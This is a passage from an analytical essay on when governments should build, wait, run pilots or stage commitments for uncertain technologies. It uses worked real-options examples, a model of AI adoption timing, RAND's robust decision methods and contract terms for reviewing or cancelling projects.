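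The example also assumes that a year is enough to reveal the winner for certain. Suppose instead that the government can learn only from a trial, which succeeds in 80% of cases where the design will win and 20% of cases where it will lose. Building only after a success is then worth 31.2, minus the cost of the trial. If the trial is a showcase that goes well 95% of the time for a winner and 90% for a loser, the figure falls to 19.4, which is less than building at once is worth.

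Research can make a project worthwhile even when building without it would lose money on average. Pindyck changes his example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the firm must build this year or never. Building then loses $100 on average. But if the firm first spends $50 on research that reveals next year's price, and builds only if the price will rise, it gains $150 on average after paying for the research.

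### When waiting lowers the odds

The most doubtful assumption is that the design's chance of winning stays at 60% while the government waits. In a coordination problem, other investors may hold back until the government moves. If waiting cuts the chance to q, waiting is worth 80q / 1.05. When q is below about 26%, this is less than 20, the value of building now, so building now is better than waiting.

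A staged commitment may be better than either. Suppose 60 of the 100 pays for a general layer that any design could use, such as land, a grid connection and a building, and the other 40 pays for equipment that suits only this design. The government builds the general layer now and buys the equipment a year later if the design has won. If this visible start keeps the chance of winning at 60%, the plan is worth

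[0.6 × (180 − 40) + 0.4 × 30] / 1.05 − 60 ≈ 31.4

This comparison assumes that the facility produces nothing until it is complete, that all of the 30 left after a failure comes from the general layer, and that building in two steps costs no more than building in one. If the delay raised the price of the equipment from 40 to 60, the staged plan would be worth no more than building everything now.

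The best plan therefore depends on how much delay reduces the design's chance. Waiting is best if it leaves the design at least a 41% chance. Below that, the staged plan is better, provided the general layer is enough to keep other investors interested. The staged plan also beats building everything now if the general layer keeps the chance above 49%.

A government should not take private investors' caution as proof that waiting is best for the public. In the model of Texas power supply by Crosier and colleagues, falling prices discourage investors but benefit customers. Shortages can also limit how long a government can wait. Crosier and colleagues cite a warning from the head of Exelon, a large American utility, that regions short of power could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027.

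### What a pilot adds

In September 2026, Gaurav Tewari of the AI investment firm Omega Venture Partners published *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how a company should time its adoption of AI. In the model, the company has three choices.

If a company deploys AI now, it pays the full cost and benefits from today's AI at once, but next year it captures only part of the progress in AI because its engineers built the system around older models. If it waits, it pays nothing now and deploys next year only if the AI available then makes that profitable. If it runs a pilot, it pays a small amount and earns nothing this year, but it learns how to prepare its data, check the AI's work and train its staff. It can still decline to deploy next year, and if it does deploy, it gets more out of the system than if it had only waited.

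Let k be the company's skill at using AI, M the quality of next year's AI, A the importance of the task and I the cost of full deployment. Next year's profit is AkM − I, or zero if the company declines. A pilot that costs p and raises the company's skill by ℓ beats waiting when

p < δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(AkM − I, 0)]

where E is the average over the possible values of M and δ discounts next year's money. In words, a pilot is worth its cost only if it adds more than that to the value of next year's decision. A polished demonstration that teaches the company nothing it can reuse has an ℓ of almost zero, so it can't justify much spending.

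The pilot must also beat deploying at once. Whether it does depends mainly on how much of the later progress an installed system can capture, which Tewari calls its modularity. In Tewari's illustration of how the ranking changes, today's AI has a quality of 1, deployment costs 2 and the pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected quality of next year's AI | Progress an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
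|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If next year's AI has an expected quality of 1.8, deploying now is best when the system can capture at least 48% of the progress. The threshold rises to 73% at an expected quality of 2.4, so faster progress can make AI more valuable and immediate deployment less attractive. This does not always hold, since the threshold is 66% at an expected quality of 1.4. Greater uncertainty about next year's AI, with the same average quality, raises the value of a pilot and of waiting but does not change the value of deploying now.

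Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real companies. The model leaves out competitors, treats modularity as free and assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. More important for governments, it measures AI on a single scale, so AI can improve quickly or slowly but no design can lose outright to another. In the model, a company's pilot also has no effect on which AI wins, whereas a large public purchase might have one in practice.

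The model also counts only the company's profit. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could affect the whole economy, is closer to a government's position because it finds the investment path that gives people the most consumption over time. Its designers likewise expect uncertainty about the returns to moderate investment in AI. But GATE does not model a choice between competing designs, so a government can't use it to pick one.

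Tewari's condition for a useful pilot still applies to public projects, so a city that pays for a pilot should be able to name the skills, data or software it would keep if the supplier or the design changed. Tewari adds that subsidising access to AI may achieve little if organisations lack the skills to use it, and that procurement rules can help by requiring systems that can switch models.

### Pilots that nobody can stop

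All these calculations assume that the government will abandon a losing design. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that organisations often can't, and that many of their staged projects are therefore not real options. A share option has a market price that its owner can't change and a fixed expiry date, while a pilot usually has neither. Its managers can prove that a technology works in one market, but nobody can prove that it will never work, because it might with another year, more money or different customers.

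For a senior official who funds twenty projects, cancelling one is routine, but it may end the career of that project's manager. Staff at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally agreed to end but that were repeatedly reprieved.

In the worked example, the staged plan is worth 31.4 if the government stops when the design loses. If it buys the equipment in the second year anyway, the plan is worth 16.2, less than building everything now. The staged plan loses its advantage over building now if the chance that the government continues after a failure exceeds 75%. Waiting also loses value if the government builds next year whatever it has learned. It is then worth only 19.0, the value of building now with a year's delay.

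Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing milestones, deadlines and target markets at the start, but they acknowledge that strict rules can lose discoveries the project did not set out to make. For example, engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project wrote KLIC, the software that let their programs run without special hardware, after the main project had ended. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that commentators who treated abandonment as a matter of good management had ignored this strategic trade-off. A government can ease the trade-off by closing the pilot on time and letting its engineers compete for new money with whatever they have found.

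### Planning without probabilities

Critics of the options approach can also object that nobody knows the 60%. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a method called Robust Decision Making for such cases. Planners run a computer model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They then look for the conditions in which the plan fails and change it to fail less often. People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on a plan that works tolerably well in all the futures they fear.

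*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. RAND tested the agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, in 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed when three things happened together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and unusually large effects of climate change on imported water. The agency then considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set threshold, and acting if it had. That change alone cut the number of expensive futures to about 30. Adding early investment in recycling and water storage cut it to 25.

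Even without probabilities, the same approach works for the facility. The three futures to consider are that the design wins whatever the government does, wins only if the government starts now, or loses.

| Plan | Design wins anyway | Design wins only if the government starts now | Design loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 80 | 80 | −70 |
| Wait a year | 76.2 | 0 | 0 |
| General layer first | 73.3 | 73.3 | −31.4 |

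In each of the three futures, the staged plan is at most 31.4 worse than the best option, though it is never the best itself. Building everything now can be as much as 70 worse, and waiting as much as 80. A cautious government could choose the staged plan for this reason without agreeing on how likely each future is.

But it would still be judging likelihood when it decided which futures to include. If nobody seriously believes that delay could make the design fail, the middle column does not belong in the table, and by the earlier figures the staged plan does 14.3 worse than waiting. Philosophers have begun to examine the rule behind the method, robust satisficing, or choosing a plan that does well enough in many futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) look to decision theory and voting theory for reasons to follow it. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*,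 Lempert (2025) defends the method on practical grounds, arguing that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive.

Planners can apply part of the method without a computer. Lempert's chapter in the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), edited by Marchau and colleagues, describes a technique that RAND first developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions that the plan cannot succeed without and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost to watch, an action to take now to make failure less likely, and another to take if the assumption begins to fail. For the American vehicle band, one such assumption was that carmakers would fit radios without a legal requirement, and the natural signpost was the share of new cars sold with a radio.

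Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, take the idea further by planning what should follow when a policy stops working. They developed their method for water management in the Netherlands. Every policy has a "sell-by date", when it no longer meets its objective. The date depends on how conditions change, and a rough estimate is enough. Planners then draw the possible sequences of policies as a metro map, on which a terminus marks where a policy stops working and transfer stations show which policies could replace it. A cheap first step may look less attractive once the map shows that it will last five years and that switching to any later policy will be expensive.

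A switch has to begin well before the sell-by date. Utah's transport department expected to need about 25 months to replace its vehicle radios, so a warning a year ahead would have come too late. The comparison with water is weakest here, because a water agency can watch demand rise slowly for decades, while neural networks went from a minority interest to the leading approach in image recognition within a few years of 2012. Reviewing plans every five years would be too slow for chips, though it may suit substations.

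### Changing the odds on purpose

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that states have often created markets themselves, and she rejects the idea that a government should wait, like a cautious investor, for the market to reveal a winner. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that governments paid for when private investors would not. If governments had also waited for proof, these technologies might never have been developed.

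Adner and Levinthal's distinction between "wait and see" and "act and see" supports part of this argument. Option theory fits best when the uncertainty will resolve whatever the investor does, as with a share price, and fits badly when the investor's own actions affect the outcome. In the worked example, suppose that building now raises the design's chance of winning from 60% to s. Building now is then worth 150s − 70, which is more than the value of waiting if s is above about 77%. A government that can persuade enough other buyers to join it should therefore commit, even though the ordinary options calculation favours waiting.

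However, a government that helps a design win has not shown that the design was the best. If early purchases tip the market towards a facility worth 120 and away from a rival worth 180, the government makes 20 on its cost of 100 and may never find out that it could have made 80. Officials also tend to overrate their influence. Reserving a band for DSRC did not get carmakers to adopt it, whereas the Defense Department could require TCP/IP on a network it controlled.

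Mazzucato's own advice reduces the danger, because she wants governments to set a goal and support several routes to it. She also wants the public to share in the gains. In 2009 and 2010 the US Energy Department backed the solar company Solyndra with a $535 million loan guarantee and lent Tesla $465 million. Solyndra went bankrupt, and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan early with interest, but taxpayers got no share of its later growth. A government that regularly takes such risks needs some of the gains to pay for the failures, for instance through a small ownership stake.

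### Contract terms that keep the choice open

Whichever approach a government prefers, it can write the power to stop or switch into the contract or licence. An expiry date addresses Adner and Levinthal's point that nobody can prove failure. If a reservation ends after ten years unless the regulator renews it, its supporters have to show that it is working, rather than its critics having to show that it never will. The regulator should publish the renewal test at the start. For a slow technology, the test should measure an early sign of success. NHTSA expected vehicle radios to prevent no crashes in the first year even with a mandate, so sales of equipped cars would have been a fair early test, unlike a fall in crashes.

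Use-it-or-lose-it conditions suit scarce resources such as spectrum, grid capacity and computer time. The holder keeps only as much as it has put to real use by a given date. The contract must define use carefully, because a company can switch on a few devices just to keep its claim. When companies depend on each other to adopt a technology, the condition should apply to the whole industry, since no carmaker can make a radio network useful alone. The FCC could have told carmakers in 1999 that they would keep 30 megahertz regardless, and the other 45 only if a stated share of new cars had radios by 2010. Where the holder can pay, a charge for unused capacity has a similar effect, as with AEP Ohio's minimum bills.

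A review trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a date and a consequence. Britain's Isambard-AI costs about 35 pence per GPU-hour to run, excluding construction. If the rent for equivalent computing in Britain stayed below 35 pence for six months, the government would save money by renting and switching the machine off. A contract could set that threshold in advance. Somebody who did not promote the project, such as the finance ministry, should make the decision using independently audited figures.

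Suppliers will want payment for accepting such terms. In the worked example, the government could promise the equipment supplier a cancellation fee of up to 30 if the design loses, and the staged plan would still be worth at least as much as building everything now. A fee above 40, the price of the equipment, would make no sense, because the government could buy the equipment for less and leave it unused.

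The contract should also settle who pays if a public body forces a switch. Full compensation would encourage agencies to buy carelessly, and no compensation would teach them to wait, as Utah's experience probably did. A fair compromise is to pay for the unused part of the equipment's life. If a radio should last ten years and the regulator bans it after six, the owner would receive 40% of the replacement cost. Utah would have received about $600,000 of its $1.5 million if all its radios had been six years old. The body that orders the switch should pay from its own budget or collect the money from those who gain, so that it considers the cost before deciding.

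These terms let a government change course, which makes everyone else less certain. Pindyck concludes that if a government wants firms to invest, stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives. A government can offer both by ruling out any change before the review date and publishing the grounds for making changes afterwards. If the FCC had announced in 1999 that it would review the vehicle band in 2009 and not before, carmakers would have known that the rules for the band would stay the same for ten years.
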